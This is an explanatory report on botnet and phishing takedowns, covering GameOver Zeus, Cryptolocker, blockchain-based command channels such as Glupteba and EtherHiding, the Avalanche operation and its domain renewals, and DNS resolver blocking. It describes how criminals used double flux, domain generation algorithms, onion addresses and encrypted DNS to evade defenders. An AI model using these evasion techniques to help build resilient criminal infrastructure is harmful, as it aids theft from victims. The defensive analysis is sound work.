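Researchers started with the peer lists. In an example from Sandee and colleagues, a machine that had listed ten other infected computers ended up with two entries, both sinkholes. When poisoned machines answered their neighbours' requests for peers, they passed on the false entries, including to machines that the researchers could not contact directly because they were behind routers. FBI agent Elliott Peterson told Motherboard that the team needed to control fewer than ten nodes.

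This stopped updates from spreading, but stolen data could still flow through the proxy nodes. Each infected machine kept a list of up to 20 proxies and switched only when its current one stopped responding, so adding false proxies to the list was not enough. Internet providers therefore gave the investigators control of the existing proxy nodes. Police also seized servers in 11 countries, according to *Botnet Takedowns* (Addis and Garrick, 2014), slides by a Shadowserver specialist and an officer of Britain's National Crime Agency.

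The generated domains were the third channel. American organisations ran five of the six top-level domains, and the court ordered them to redirect the generated names to a substitute server. The Russian registry was outside the court's jurisdiction but blocked the .ru names. As a precaution, the judge had also ordered 20 US internet providers to block those names. By November the Russian block was working well enough that the *Second Amended Preliminary Injunction* (2014) from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania no longer required the providers to do so.

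The defenders also used the fallback themselves. When an isolated machine looked up one of the redirected names, the substitute server gave it a new peer list full of sinkholes.

Prosecutors attached lists of future domain names to the order, including some not yet registered, so the judge did not have to approve each new batch. The order also barred the government from collecting the content of victims' communications through the substitute server. But no one appeared in court for the defendants, and such orders expire while the algorithm keeps producing names.

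Participants disagree about whether the gang resisted. One of the two experts who spoke anonymously to Krebs on Security in June 2014 was surprised that it had not fought back. A year later, Peterson said that Evgeniy Bogachev, the Russian whom prosecutors named as the botnet's leader, had noticed the operation within an hour and struggled to regain control for four or five hours. Peterson's account is probably more reliable, because it is more specific and because the experts in 2014 were withholding details in case the gang could still recover.

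The same operation disabled Cryptolocker, ransomware that GameOver Zeus often installed. Mandak (2014), in *Judge lets US intercept info from hacked computers (Update)*, reported that a police department in Massachusetts had paid $750 to recover its files. Cryptolocker had no peer-to-peer network. It used its own DGA to find its server, from which it had to obtain an encryption key before it could encrypt files. With the server gone and the generated names blocked, new copies could not encrypt anything. Other gangs soon replaced it with CryptoWall, which demanded $500.

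### Infections before and after

Published counts of infected machines differ widely. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* gives researchers' estimate of 500,000 to 1 million machines worldwide, a quarter of them in the United States. *GameOver* (2014), by CrowdStrike, which took part in the operation, claims more than two million. It does not give the period its count covers, and no other source gives a figure close to it. The figures prosecutors gave the court, reported in CRN's *DOJ*, are better for measuring the decline because they are the same kind of count, taken a month apart.

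| Date | Infected machines | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | About 140,000 | IDs seen in one day by Rossow and colleagues |
| 30 May 2014 | About 300,000 | Peterson's estimate, in Motherboard |
| 3 June 2014 | 350,000 | Prosecutors' statement in court, in Mandak |
| 6 June 2014 | 200,407 | Status report to the court, in CRN |
| 7 July 2014 | 137,863 | Status report to the court, in CRN |
| August 2015 | About 30,000 | Peterson's estimate, in Motherboard |

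The drop between 3 and 6 June almost certainly reflects a change in the counting method. The 31% fall over the following month is more believable, and prosecutors credited it to internet providers and victims who removed the malware. If Peterson's later estimate is comparable, the number then fell by an average of about 11% a month, so the clean-up slowed once the easier cases were done but was still much faster than Conficker's.

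The infection counts also understate how much the gang lost. By July, all or nearly all the active machines were communicating only with the substitute server, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. The gang could no longer use the malware on the 137,863 machines that were still infected.

### The version that went back to domain names

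On 10 July 2014, about six weeks after the takeover, spam began to carry a new version of GameOver Zeus as an attachment. According to a second article from Krebs on Security (2014), the new version shared about 90% of its code with the original but had no peer-to-peer network. It relied on a new DGA that produced 1,000 names a day instead of 1,000 a week. The names led to servers hidden behind a double-flux network, which the gang rented from another group. Dell SecureWorks found that this network typically had several hundred to several thousand machines, mostly in Russia and Ukraine, and that dozens of malware families had used it over the previous year.

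The security company Zscaler called the change a step backward, since the peer-to-peer version had been harder to disrupt. Within a day, Dell SecureWorks had shown the new version's weakness by registering one of the generated names, which 177 infected machines contacted in 12 hours. Arbor Networks, another security company, registered names for five dates later that month. SC Magazine reported that Arbor's daily count of victims rose from 429 to 8,494 after a large spam campaign, then fell to 6,173.

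The advantage for the gang was speed. In Threatpost's *Gameover Zeus Botnet Rebuilds*, Dave Loftus of Arbor explained that a centralised botnet is the simplest to build, while a peer-to-peer one takes longer to engineer but withstands disruption better. The gang was also starting again with no infected machines, and a peer-to-peer network needs enough reachable machines to keep its peer lists useful, whereas a domain name works from the first infection. The gang bought its first domain from the Chinese registrar TodayNIC, which Krebs described as one of many that asked no questions.

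The new version also revived an old objection to takedowns. Andrew Conway, who analysed spam data from the security company Cloudmark, argued in a comment on the Krebs article that a botnet's value depends more on new infections than on its size, because a newly infected computer has fresh passwords to steal and can be held to ransom once. By Conway's figures, spam fell for two weeks after the operation but was back at its late-May level by the end of June. This is a fair reason to doubt that takedowns alone stop a gang whose leaders remain free, as Bogachev did. But Arbor's sinkholes recorded only 12,353 addresses for the new version over the second half of July, a small fraction of the old botnet, and the gang never regained the machines it had lost.

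### Names that no registrar can suspend

A peer-to-peer botnet can operate mostly without domain names. Some other systems let software look up a service without a registrar or registry that could withdraw the entry.

One way around the DNS is Tor, a network that sends traffic through several volunteers' computers to hide who is communicating with whom. A service on Tor has an onion address, which in the current format is 56 letters and digits followed by .onion. The owner's software generates a cryptographic key and computes the address from it. No registrar sells the address, and nobody can take it over without the secret half of the key. Tor also hides the server's IP address, so defenders can't complain to the hosting provider until they find out where the server is.

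Investigators have sometimes located servers hidden by Tor. In 2014 the FBI found the server of Silk Road 2.0, a drug market, and arrested the man accused of running it. Malware that uses Tor is also easy to notice because it has to include the Tor software. In late summer 2013 the number of Tor users jumped from roughly one million to more than five million within weeks because a botnet known as Mevade or Sefnit had installed Tor on its machines. Gardiner, Cova and Nagaraja (2014), in *Command & Control Understanding, Denying and Detecting*, advise organisations to block anonymity networks they do not need, which would stop such malware on an office network from reaching its servers. Gateway websites let ordinary browsers open onion addresses, but they have ordinary domain names, and their operators can block an address after a complaint.

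Namecoin, which began in 2011, stores names ending in .bit in a blockchain, a public record that many computers copy and extend. Nobody can delete past entries, and only the holder of a name's secret key can change where the name points, so no registry can suspend it, even under a court order. A server behind a .bit name is less protected than one on Tor, because the record normally shows the server's IP address, and its hosting provider can disconnect it.

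Ordinary resolvers cannot look up .bit names, so malware had to use the few that could. The best known belonged to OpenNIC, a volunteer project that runs an alternative to the official DNS. In 2019 it stopped resolving .bit names because malware used them heavily and security companies were blocklisting its resolvers. The names remained in the blockchain, but malware that depended on OpenNIC could no longer look them up.

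Glupteba, a botnet of about a million Windows computers in 2021, used the Bitcoin blockchain only as a backup. If an infected machine lost contact with its command servers, it searched the blockchain for transactions from particular wallets. The operators had attached short encrypted messages to these transactions, each containing the domain name of a new server. A registrar could still suspend that name, but the operators could then announce another for the price of a transaction.

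Google sued the alleged operators in December 2021 and had their servers disconnected, but it could not remove the messages. The botnet was active again by June 2022. Even so, Google reported that November that the number of infected machines had fallen by 78%, so the backup had not saved most of the network. The permanent record also helped researchers, because the malware contained the keys for decrypting the messages. Anyone who extracted the keys could read every domain the operators had ever announced and when they had announced it.

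In a newer technique called EtherHiding, criminals store malicious code itself on a blockchain, inside a smart contract. This is a small program that anyone can read but only its owner can update, if its author has allowed updates. *New Group on the Block* (Magee, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes a criminal group that has used the technique since late 2023. The group breaks into WordPress websites and adds a short script to their pages. When someone visits, the script fetches instructions from a contract on the BNB Smart Chain, which lead to malware that steals passwords. By updating the contract once, the group can change the next stage of the attack on every hacked site. *DPRK Adopts EtherHiding* (Kojusner, Wallace and Dobson, 2025) reports that a North Korean group had adopted the technique to steal cryptocurrency, the first time Google's analysts had seen a state-backed group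 use it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hackers Use EtherHiding to Steal Crypto* describes the contract as a resilient command server. Defenders cannot seize it, and reading it leaves no transaction to show who did so. But a browser does not hold a copy of the blockchain, so it has to query one through a company's server, usually at an ordinary domain name. That company can refuse requests for a known malicious contract, and an employer can block the company's domain on its own network. Attackers can switch to another provider, so refusing requests works only if enough providers do it. Attackers also pay a fee for each update, and investigators can follow the payments that funded it.

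### Why phishers still buy ordinary names

All these methods need software on the victim's computer that is programmed to look in the right place. GameOver Zeus was already running on a computer when it contacted its peers, and Glupteba's malware was set to watch particular wallets. A phisher has to rely on a link and the victim's browser. A standard browser cannot open an onion address, most resolvers return an error for a .bit name, and a smart contract does nothing until a web page runs a script that reads it. The victim has to be able to reach that page, which is why the criminals in Google's first report needed hacked WordPress sites. The owner of one of those sites can end the attack there by removing the script, even though the contract remains.

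A link can avoid the DNS by using a bare IP address, but the address does not resemble a bank's name, and the link stops working permanently when the hosting provider disconnects the server. The phisher can avoid buying a domain by putting the page on a hacked website or a free hosting service, but those also depend on ordinary domain names that somebody can suspend. The thieves behind GameOver Zeus could do without fake bank domains because their malware altered the real bank's pages inside the victim's browser. Without malware on the phone, the parcel-company phisher would have to persuade people to install Tor before they could see a fake page hosted there.

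## The Avalanche takedown of 2016 and the yearly renewals that followed

Avalanche used more domain names than any other phishing gang. Researchers first noticed it in December 2008 and named it after the flood of phishing emails it sent. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that counts such attacks, attributed 66% of all phishing in the second half of 2009 to Avalanche. By 2016 it had become a hosting service that other criminals rented, and the authorities had to deal with more than 800,000 domain names to shut it down.

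### From phishing gang to rented network

Avalanche may have been a continuation of Rock Phish, which disappeared in 2008. Both gangs bought domains in bulk, put several fake bank sites on each and used fast flux. *Behind the Botnet* (Miedema, 2022), a master's thesis based on data that German police collected, describes how Avalanche adapted. Its early sites ran on hijacked home computers, so defenders tried to suspend the domain names. The gang then registered names wherever complaints were answered slowly. In 2010, more than 70% of its domains ended in .kr or .pl.

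Avalanche's domains lasted half as long as other phishing domains because so many defenders were watching for them. Interdomain, a Spanish registrar, got rid of the gang by requiring buyers to enter a code sent to a mobile phone. In November 2009 security companies briefly shut the network down, and the number of attacks fell from more than 26,000 in October to 59 the following April.

By then banks had made stolen passwords harder to use, so the gang began to spread the Zeus malware, which let thieves work from the victim's computer. It later rented its network to other criminals, and its administrators advertised a "fast fluxing bulletproof hosting service" on Russian-language forums. Shadowserver's *Avalanche* (2016) lists 20 malware families that used the network, including banking trojans and ransomware.

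### Three layers of servers

Miedema had access to almost 13 terabytes of data from 19 of the network's machines, including copies of disks, wiretaps and two of the administrators' databases. The data show a network with three layers. The first was servers the gang had broken into by exploiting weak passwords. Unlike the home computers of 2007, these machines had fast connections and seldom went offline. They relayed traffic and also acted as name servers, which made this a double-flux network. The second layer was 16 rented servers, only two of them from the same hosting company. The third layer, behind these, was a central control server and the customers' own malware servers.

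When an infected computer looked up a customer's domain, its query went to one of the hijacked machines. That machine most likely passed the query to the second layer, which checked a database for the relays assigned to the domain and returned one of their addresses. The infected computer then connected to that relay, which forwarded its traffic through the second layer to the customer's server. Anyone who traced the connection from the infected computer therefore found only the relay, which was another victim's machine.

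The administrators also watched for removals. Their software regularly sent a test request through the relays to find any that had stopped working. It also checked the gang's domains against Spamhaus's public blocklists, which had flagged 144 of the 916 domains in one database. Another server probably backed up the central one every two hours. The gang bought domains from nine registrars, in places including Hong Kong, Pakistan and the Bahamas, and used false or stolen identities where the registrar offered no privacy service. A hosting company or registrar acting alone could remove one part of the network, but the gang soon noticed and replaced it.

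However, each test request passed through several layers, so police who tapped one server could work out the addresses and roles of others.

The service was cheap, at $25 to $35 for a domain and $100 to $150 for a server. The 59 customers in the data stayed for an average of five and a half months. Miedema estimates revenue at $7,500 a month, based on nearly $60,000 of customer spending over eight months, but the dates given for those records span ten months, which would make it about $6,000. Either figure is far smaller than the losses linked to the network, which INTERPOL's *‘Avalanche’ network dismantled in international cyber operation* (2016) put at hundreds of millions of euros. The gang may have earned more from a second network, which recruited money mules, but the records do not cover it.

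### The operation of 30 November 2016

German police began investigating in 2012, after ransomware locked many people's computers. The servers behind it changed every week or two, and the investigators needed a warrant for each one they wanted to monitor, often from a court abroad. Many of the servers they reached were encrypted. In 2014 they found a database of 18 million stolen email addresses and passwords, and realised that Avalanche was a business serving many criminals.

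The Germans began working with the FBI in June 2015. According to *Operation Avalanche* (2017), a case report from Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, the authorities had planned to act that year but waited until late 2016 to identify the people in charge. The delay gave the gang's customers another year to steal. But if police had seized only the machines, the administrators could have rebuilt the network, because they kept backups and rented servers from 15 companies. The investigators eventually identified 16 suspects and analysed 130 terabytes of captured data.

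On 30 November 2016, authorities in 30 countries arrested five people, searched 37 premises and seized 39 servers. Hosting companies disconnected another 221 servers, about 85% of the total, after receiving abuse reports. Avalanche had survived such reports for years, but this time they arrived together, while police were seizing the other servers and taking control of the domain names.

According to Krebs on Security (2018), Gennady Kapkanov, Avalanche's alleged leader, allegedly fired a Kalashnikov through his front door as police prepared to raid his home in Poltava, Ukraine, and then tried to escape. AP's *Ukraine police say they've rearrested cybercrime ringleader* reports that the authorities released him almost immediately after his arrest, amid allegations of corruption, and he disappeared. Police found him in Kyiv on 25 February 2018 with a Ukrainian passport in another name, according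 to RFE/RL's *Ukraine Rearrests Alleged Mastermind Of Global Cybercrime Gang*. The Kyiv Post then reported that a court in Poltava had ordered him held for 60 days without bail. There seems to be no public record of a verdict.

Kapkanov was free for almost 15 months, but the network did not return. The seizure of the servers explains part of this, but a leader with enough money could have rented new ones. To regain control of the infected computers, he would also have needed a domain name that their malware was programmed to contact.

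### Why there were so many domain names

The operation left the malware on victims' computers. Because the malware families that used Avalanche had domain generation algorithms, any generated domain left available would have given the criminals a way to regain control of those computers.

The German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE computed the names that the malware might use over the following year. Shadowserver's *Avalanche 1,2,3…* (2018) counts 832,000 names under 60 domain endings, in 57 jurisdictions. That averages about 2,300 names a day, less than a twentieth of the daily number that Conficker's third version produced.

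FKIE could list a full year of domain names at once because the algorithms that generated them were predictable. *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints* (Le Pochat, Van hamme and colleagues, 2020) explains that some malware generates names from information nobody knows in advance, as Bedep did with currency exchange rates. None of the Avalanche families did this. Some of their names would work for only one day, while those of the banking trojan Tiny Banker never expired.

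The vast majority of the names were unregistered, and the registries blocked them from sale. If a criminal appeared to have registered a name, the authorities seized it and pointed it to Shadowserver's sinkholes. They left a name alone if it seemed to belong to a legitimate owner or another security organisation. This was the first large operation for the Registrar of Last Resort, which held many of the sinkholed names.

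The legal basis varied from country to country. Prosecutors obtained court orders where a court could order a registry to act. Elsewhere they relied on registries to cooperate voluntarily, and Shadowserver credits the contacts its registrar had built up in the industry. ICANN helped secure the registries' cooperation but could not order country registries to act.

Some countries' laws did not allow the authorities to seize domains that did not yet exist, called "unborn" domains. A cybercrime expert at Eurojust advised that this would not be a problem, because the names would have been "born" by the time the authorities acted. That answer works for names registered before the seizure, but it does not obviously cover the hundreds of thousands that registries were to keep unregistered. For those, the registries' willingness to block names probably mattered more.

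### The renewals and the Andromeda botnet

The blocks lasted one year. Many computers were still infected at the end of it, so the partners repeated the process in November 2017 with a new list of domain names.

They also targeted Andromeda, a malware family that had used Avalanche. The 2016 operation had left it out to protect a separate investigation by the FBI and Microsoft. Andromeda mainly installed other malware and could deliver about 80 families. Shadowserver's *Avalanche year two, this time with Andromeda* (2017) describes the arrest of a suspect in Belarus on 29 November, the closure of seven command servers in six countries and the sinkholing of 1,500 domains under court orders. About two million IP addresses contacted the sinkholes in the first 48 hours.

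The partners hoped that a third round would be unnecessary. But they had not been able to get one .ru domain, which was not for sale and did not point to a sinkhole. It went back on sale in August 2018, and Shadowserver bought it. More than two million additional addresses began to contact the sinkhole through that domain alone. If a criminal had bought it first, those machines would have been contacting the buyer for commands. Shadowserver then lost the domain for part of October and November because of a mistaken abuse report in Russia.

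The discovery helped persuade the authorities to carry out a third round, although German courts could not issue orders this time. The US Department of Justice and the FBI obtained American court orders instead, and the German prosecutor wrote letters of support to registries outside the courts' jurisdiction. The third list covered 78 domain endings.

| Date | Names on the new list | Addresses contacting the sinkholes each day |
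|---|---|---|
| First year, from November 2016 | 832,000 | About 100,000 |
| Second year, from November 2017 | 840,000 | About 1.3 million, after the addition of Andromeda |
| August 2018 | One .ru domain | More than 2 million |
| December 2018 | 854,000 | About 1.6 million |
| January 2020 | Almost 2 million, for five years | More than 2 million |

The large increases in the table came when defenders added Andromeda and then found the .ru domain. These steps revealed machines that had been infected all along, so the increases do not show that the infections were spreading. The table also shows that the clean-up was slow. Shadowserver called the decline in Andromeda infections disappointing, even though its daily reports included them.

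The first-year figure is also much lower than INTERPOL's estimate of at least 500,000 infected computers a day. The missing Andromeda machines may account for much of the gap. Several computers in one office can also share an IP address, and some owners had probably removed the malware.

### Telling innocent owners from criminals

Randomly generated domain names sometimes match real ones. Nymaim, one of the Avalanche malware families, was due to generate arbres.com ("arbres" is French for "trees") for use on 9 March 2018. The lists also included names that programmers had written into the malware, such as sixt.com, a car rental company's website, which Nymaim used to disguise its traffic. Le Pochat and colleagues studied how to keep such names off the list of domains to seize.

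Fewer than one in 200 of the names on the 2017 list were registered, which left 3,719 to examine. Security organisations had already sinkholed 1,177 of them. Prosecutors checked the other 2,542 by hand and judged 1,397, or 55%, to be legitimate. In 2018 the legitimate share was 72%. Seizing every registered name that was not already sinkholed would have harmed more innocent owners than criminals.

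The usual signs of a malicious domain were of little help. The criminals had not yet used most of these names, so there were no attacks to detect. They needed only one working name at a time, so they did not have to buy in bulk as spammers do. The investigators also avoided visiting the sites because that might have alerted the criminals.

The researchers therefore looked for signs that someone had invested in a domain. They gave a machine-learning program 36 kinds of information about each domain, such as its age, how often people looked it up and whether the Internet Archive had saved its pages. The two most useful measures were the time from registration to expiry and the domain's age at the takedown. Criminals could register domains years in advance to appear legitimate, but this would cost more and give defenders longer to find them.

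When the researchers trained the program on the 2017 decisions and tested it on the 2018 names, it classified 84.3% of them correctly. Labeling every name legitimate would have been correct for 72%. The program had been more accurate on names from the same year as its training data, so the differences between legitimate and malicious domains had apparently changed. Adding prosecutors' decisions on 15% of the 2018 names raised its accuracy only to 86.4%.

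The system was accurate enough because the program decided the clear cases and investigators decided the doubtful ones. Together they reached 97.6% accuracy, counting the investigators' decisions as correct, and this division reduced the manual work by 66.2%.

In 2019 the authorities used the system on 5,998 names, and it reduced the manual work by 76.9%. The researchers could not measure its accuracy that year because its classifications had influenced the final decisions. In the earlier test, it had wrongly classed 2.3% of legitimate names as malicious and 2.6% of malicious names as legitimate. At those rates, the authorities would have taken about 110 domains from innocent owners in the 2019 round and left about 27 with criminals.

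At least one innocent owner lost a domain. *Sinkholed*, a blog post by the owner of susam.in, describes how the domain moved to another registrant on 26 November 2019 without permission or notice. The owner had used it for a personal website for 12 years and took three days to notice the loss because a cached DNS answer hid the change. The domain's age should have made it an easy case, since age was among the program's strongest signs of a legitimate owner. It is unclear whether the program or a person made the mistake. The owner eventually recovered the domain, but Le Pochat and colleagues note that challenging a wrongful seizure can be slow and confusing.

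The harm from missed malicious names is harder to weigh against the harm from wrongful seizures. A single name can matter to two million machines, as the .ru domain did, but most generated names work for only a short time, and a criminal has to be ready to use them. An innocent owner whose name is seized loses the website and email at once. It would therefore be reasonable to accept more manual work to reduce wrongful seizures, especially as the owners get no warning. The researchers found that with a target error rate of 0.5% instead of 2%, the program could have decided only 35.7% of the names by itself.

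The system's accuracy fell most when the researchers removed registration records. Since 2018, European privacy law has led registries and registrars to hide many of the details in these records. This protects ordinary owners' privacy, but it can make it harder for investigators to recognise them as legitimate.

### What happens to a name after its seizure

A seized domain can be registered again if no one maintains the seizure. *Cracking the Wall of Confinement* (Alowaisheq, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examined 625,692 domains that 19 organisations and various registrars had taken down over six years. It checked which names a registrar offered for sale and found that about 350,000, or 56%, were available again. Of the names taken down in the previous ten months, 14% were already available.

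This was less dangerous for some names than for others. About half of the released domains came from domain generation algorithms, and a name that malware contacts on only one day is useless to its operator afterwards. But Tiny Banker's names had no such time limit, and a pharmacy's old customers might return to a familiar address.

The researchers confirmed only two cases in which criminals had reused a seized domain. One, on-drugstore.com, sold illegal medicines before each of its three seizures. The other belonged to a hacker group that lost it to the FBI in 2012 and registered it again in 2017. This is weak evidence that reuse is rare, because the researchers looked for it in archived web pages, which can show that a pharmacy has reopened but would normally miss a server that controls malware.

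Defenders also lost control of names still in their sinkholes. The Conficker Working Group had pointed many of its names to name servers under three domains of its own, and it let all three expire in February 2011. Strangers bought them while 88,392 seized names still depended on those name servers, so the new owners could decide where visitors to those names went. Almost 30,000 .info names still pointed to the expired domains in July 2018.

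The FBI made a similar mistake with carders.org, a domain it had seized in 2012. It stopped using Amazon's DNS service for the domain, but the .org registry's records still pointed to Amazon. The researchers opened an Amazon account, gained control of the domain and directed it to their own server. The FBI did not reply to their warning, and the .org registry eventually suspended the name.

In these failures, somebody forgot to renew a domain or update a record, probably because the operation had ended and nobody was responsible for the names any more. Registries can prevent some of these failures by permanently blocking dangerous names, as the .biz registry did with one domain after the FBI's registration had expired. A permanent block suits a long string of random letters that nobody else is likely to want, but it would be much harder to justify for a name like arbres.com.

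### The cost of keeping the network down

In 2019 the partners tried to avoid another annual round by dealing with five years of domain names at once. The new list had almost two million names, bringing the total since 2016 to more than 4.3 million. That total may count some names several times, since names that never expire would have appeared in every round.

Nobody seems to have published what the renewals cost. Avalanche earned less than $100,000 a year from its customers, and registering the first year's 832,000 names at a dollar each would have cost about ten times its annual revenue, so it mattered that registries could block names without selling them. The partners still had to compute the lists, obtain court orders, check thousands of registered names and persuade dozens of registries to act. This large effort is better compared with the hundreds of millions of euros that Avalanche's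 victims lost than with the service's revenue.

The renewals seem to have worked against the original operators. At the end of 2018, Shadowserver reported that for at least three years it had kept criminals from accessing the malware they once ran through Avalanche. It was apparently counting the year that the third round would cover, since the takedown was only two years old. But the operation did not put all of Avalanche's customers out of business. Users of Smoke Loader, a program that installs other malware, evidently found other places to host it. The program was on Shadowserver's list in 2016, and Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2025) names it among the targets of Operation Endgame in May 2024, when police seized more than 100 servers and blocked over 2,000 domains.

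The five-year list expired in late 2024, and there seems to be no public account of another renewal. In 2025, Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre still included Andromeda in its guide to infection reports, more than seven years after the FBI and Microsoft took the botnet down.

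## Blocking names at the resolver, 2010 to 2026

Prosecutors needed help from registries in 57 jurisdictions to cut Avalanche's malware off from its operators. An employer or internet provider can protect its own users from the same domains without any registry's help, because it can configure the resolver those users rely on not to answer queries for those domains.

Paul Vixie proposed a standard way to block names at the resolver in July 2010. At the time he headed the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), the non-profit behind the widely used DNS software BIND. In *Response Policy Zones*, a set of slides, he argued that complaints to registrars failed even when the crime was provable, because the division of work between registries, registrars and registrants left nobody accountable.

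In the 1990s Vixie created a shared blocklist that let mail servers reject known spammers. *Taking Back the DNS*, his 2010 announcement on CircleID, applied the idea to domain names. ISC would define the format and add it to BIND, but other organisations would decide which names to list.

### Triggers and actions

A response policy zone (RPZ) is a list of rules written as ordinary DNS data. A resolver keeps its own copy and receives each change soon after the publisher makes it. *DNS Response Policy Zones (RPZ)* (Vixie and Schryver, 2016) reports that one such list had almost 8 million rules by 2016. Every rule has a trigger, which determines when it applies, and an action, which determines what answer the user gets.

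| Trigger | The rule applies when | How a criminal can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Name queried | Someone looks up a listed name | Register a new name |
| Address returned | The answer contains a listed IP address | Switch to another relay, as fast flux does every few minutes |
| Name server's name | A listed name server is responsible for the domain | Give the domain a name server with a different name |
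| Name server's address | One of the domain's name servers is at a listed address | Move the name server, as double flux does |
| User's address | The query comes from a listed computer | Not applicable: operators use this rule to isolate infected machines or exempt researchers |

A resolver most often blocks a name by answering that the domain does not exist. It can also redirect the user to another server, which may show a warning or, like a sinkhole, record the connection. A pass-through rule exempts a name from a broader rule, so the resolver returns the true answer. The resolver still stores the real records, so it can return them as soon as the publisher withdraws a mistaken rule.

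A response policy zone (RPZ) has no trigger that uses the TTL, and it does not detect fast flux by itself. Someone still has to distinguish a criminal network from a content delivery network such as Akamai before adding a rule.

### One rule against 300 domains

Suppose a gang sells pills through 300 domains, each pointing to a set of ten home computers that changes every five minutes. A blocklist of the computers' addresses would be out of date within minutes. A blocklist of the domains would need 300 rules, or 600 to cover subdomains too, and the gang could register another domain the next day.

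If all 300 domains use the name server ns1.example.net, a single rule against that name blocks them all. It also blocks any domain the gang later adds to the same server, before anyone receives a spam email about it. Vixie and Schryver considered such rules more effective than rules against domains or web addresses, because criminals find it harder to change their name servers. The extra checks make more work for the resolver.

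Double flux weakens rules that block a name server by its address, but not necessarily rules that block it by its name. The name servers in the 2007 MySpace attack changed machines but kept their names. The pharmacy that Konte and colleagues studied would have been harder to block by name server name, because it also changed those names for nearly half its domains.

A broad rule can also block innocent sites. If a florist's website used ns1.example.net, the rule would block the florist too. A resolver operator who knew about the florist could add a pass-through rule for its domain to the same list. Within a list, a rule about the queried name overrides one about its name server.

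### The main services

A resolver that blocks malicious names for its users provides a service called protective DNS. Quad9, a Swiss non-profit, runs one of the best-known public services, which anyone can use for free by setting their device's DNS server to 9.9.9.9. Quad9's *Trends H2 2025* reports that it reaches more than 100 million users.

The British and American governments run protective DNS services for public bodies. In 2022 the British service handled 810 billion queries and blocked 11 billion of them (about 1.4%), covering 420,000 different domains, according to the IETF's *Considerations for Protective DNS Server* (2026). *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (Plonka, Palacio and Perouli, 2025) also describes a free service for state and local agencies in the United States. The European Union supports DNS4EU, a public resolver that became available in 2025 and is meant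 to reduce Europeans' dependence on foreign providers.

Some large resolvers let users choose whether to have names blocked. Cloudflare blocks malware at 1.1.1.2 but not at 1.1.1.1. According to the *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022), Google's public resolver does not in principle block anything, because browsers such as Chrome and Firefox check sites against Google's list of dangerous pages.

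Quad9's *Trends H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 14 billion blocked lookups between January and June 2026 for its 50 most-blocked domains alone. One infected device can make millions of lookups, so this is not a count of prevented attacks. About a third of the lookups went to 13 domains that imitated the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update had crashed millions of computers in 2024. Eleven of the 13 drew roughly 400 million lookups each, and Quad9 thought the similar counts were a sign of automated traffic rather than real victims.

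A fall in blocked lookups is just as hard to interpret, because it can mean that a botnet has moved to other names, perhaps ones that nobody has listed. Quad9 followed six domains, apparently generated by software, that it linked to cheap Android TV boxes, some of which leave the factory with malware installed. Blocked lookups of these domains fell from more than 930 million in January to under 25 million in June. Meanwhile, lookups of two other domains that control such boxes rose from zero to 98 million a month. Quad9 concluded that the operators were replacing their names.

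Resolvers have a clear advantage against generated names. In the same six months, Quad9 blocked 195 million different names under .su, the old Soviet country code, and each drew only about three lookups. Most were probably never registered, because a botnet operator needs only a few working names. The Conficker Working Group had to ask more than 100 registries to block such names, whereas Quad9 can block them without the registries' help, but only for its own users.

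### How much they block

Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest independent test, reported in *Understanding the Implementation and Security Implications of Protective DNS Services* (2024). They sent 10,000 malicious names and 100 popular ones to 193,888 resolvers that answer queries from anyone. They classed the 17,601 resolvers (9.1%) that blocked more than 50 of the malicious names as protective. The share was 21.6% in the United States and about 1% in Russia.

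On average, the protective resolvers blocked 23% of the malware names, 19% of the phishing names and 12% of the botnet names. Of the resolvers run by well-known providers, 43% blocked fewer than 100 of the 10,000 test names. Liu and colleagues thought large providers blocked only high-risk domains to avoid upsetting their many users. The figures probably understate the protection against current threats, because the names came from public blocklists that are often slow to remove old entries.

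Other tests have produced much higher scores. Quad9's *DNS Blocking Effectiveness* cites outside tests in which Quad9 blocked more than 97% of malicious names, but acknowledges that one of Quad9's suppliers apparently used the same list as the testers. A service's score therefore depends heavily on where the test names come from.

DNS filtering providers often disagree about which names are malicious. *Dismantling Common Internet Services for Ad-Malware Detection* (2024) checked 1.2 million domains against three filtering services, including those of Cisco and Cloudflare. Of these domains, 5,784 were blocked by at least one service, but only seven were blocked by all three.

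Plonka and colleagues found similarly little agreement among free blocklists. They checked a week of real lookups from a research and education network in Wisconsin in June 2025 against three lists. Of the 1.79 million different names that users looked up, about 3,100 were on at least one list, 30 were on two, and none was on all three. One list blocked a popular name that another list's maintainer deliberately kept unblocked. The lists seldom included a reason for blocking a name, so a network's staff could not easily tell which maintainer was right.

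### Delays and mistakes

A blocklist can protect only people who click after the name is listed. Lim and colleagues found that the median phishing domain registered for abuse appeared on a blocklist 16.3 days after registration. For hacked domains the median was 86 days, though many had belonged to honest owners for most of that time. Neither figure measures how long victims were exposed, since a criminal may leave a domain unused for weeks. But phishers can collect passwords within hours, before the name is listed.

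A resolver can avoid this delay by refusing all names less than, say, a day old, but this also blocks every honest business that has just launched a website. A rule against a name server is more selective, but it works only if the criminal reuses a server that defenders already know.

There is less evidence on how often these services block harmless sites. AV-Comparatives' *DNS Test 2025* (2025) tried six services on 200 child-friendly websites and found that none blocked any of them. With a sample of 200, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, and well-known children's sites are easy cases. The test also concerned filters for adult sites. DNS4EU blocked 83% of those sites and the six services blocked between 52% and 92%, but these results are weak evidence of how well the services recognise malware.

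Liu and colleagues report that users have complained of protective services blocking even YouTube and Gmail. Only two of the 28 providers they examined clearly offered a way to report a mistake. Mistakes can also make an attack worse, as when filters blocked Hutchins's domain during WannaCry.

### Using another resolver

Users and malware can both avoid the filter by switching to a different resolver. Traditional DNS queries travel unencrypted, so a company can spot those going to an outside resolver and block or redirect them. DNS over HTTPS puts the query inside encrypted web traffic, where it looks much like a visit to a website. *Measuring the Availability and Response Times of Public Encrypted DNS Resolvers* (2022) lists dozens of services that accept such queries. A company can block the services it knows about, but it has to keep that list up to date too.

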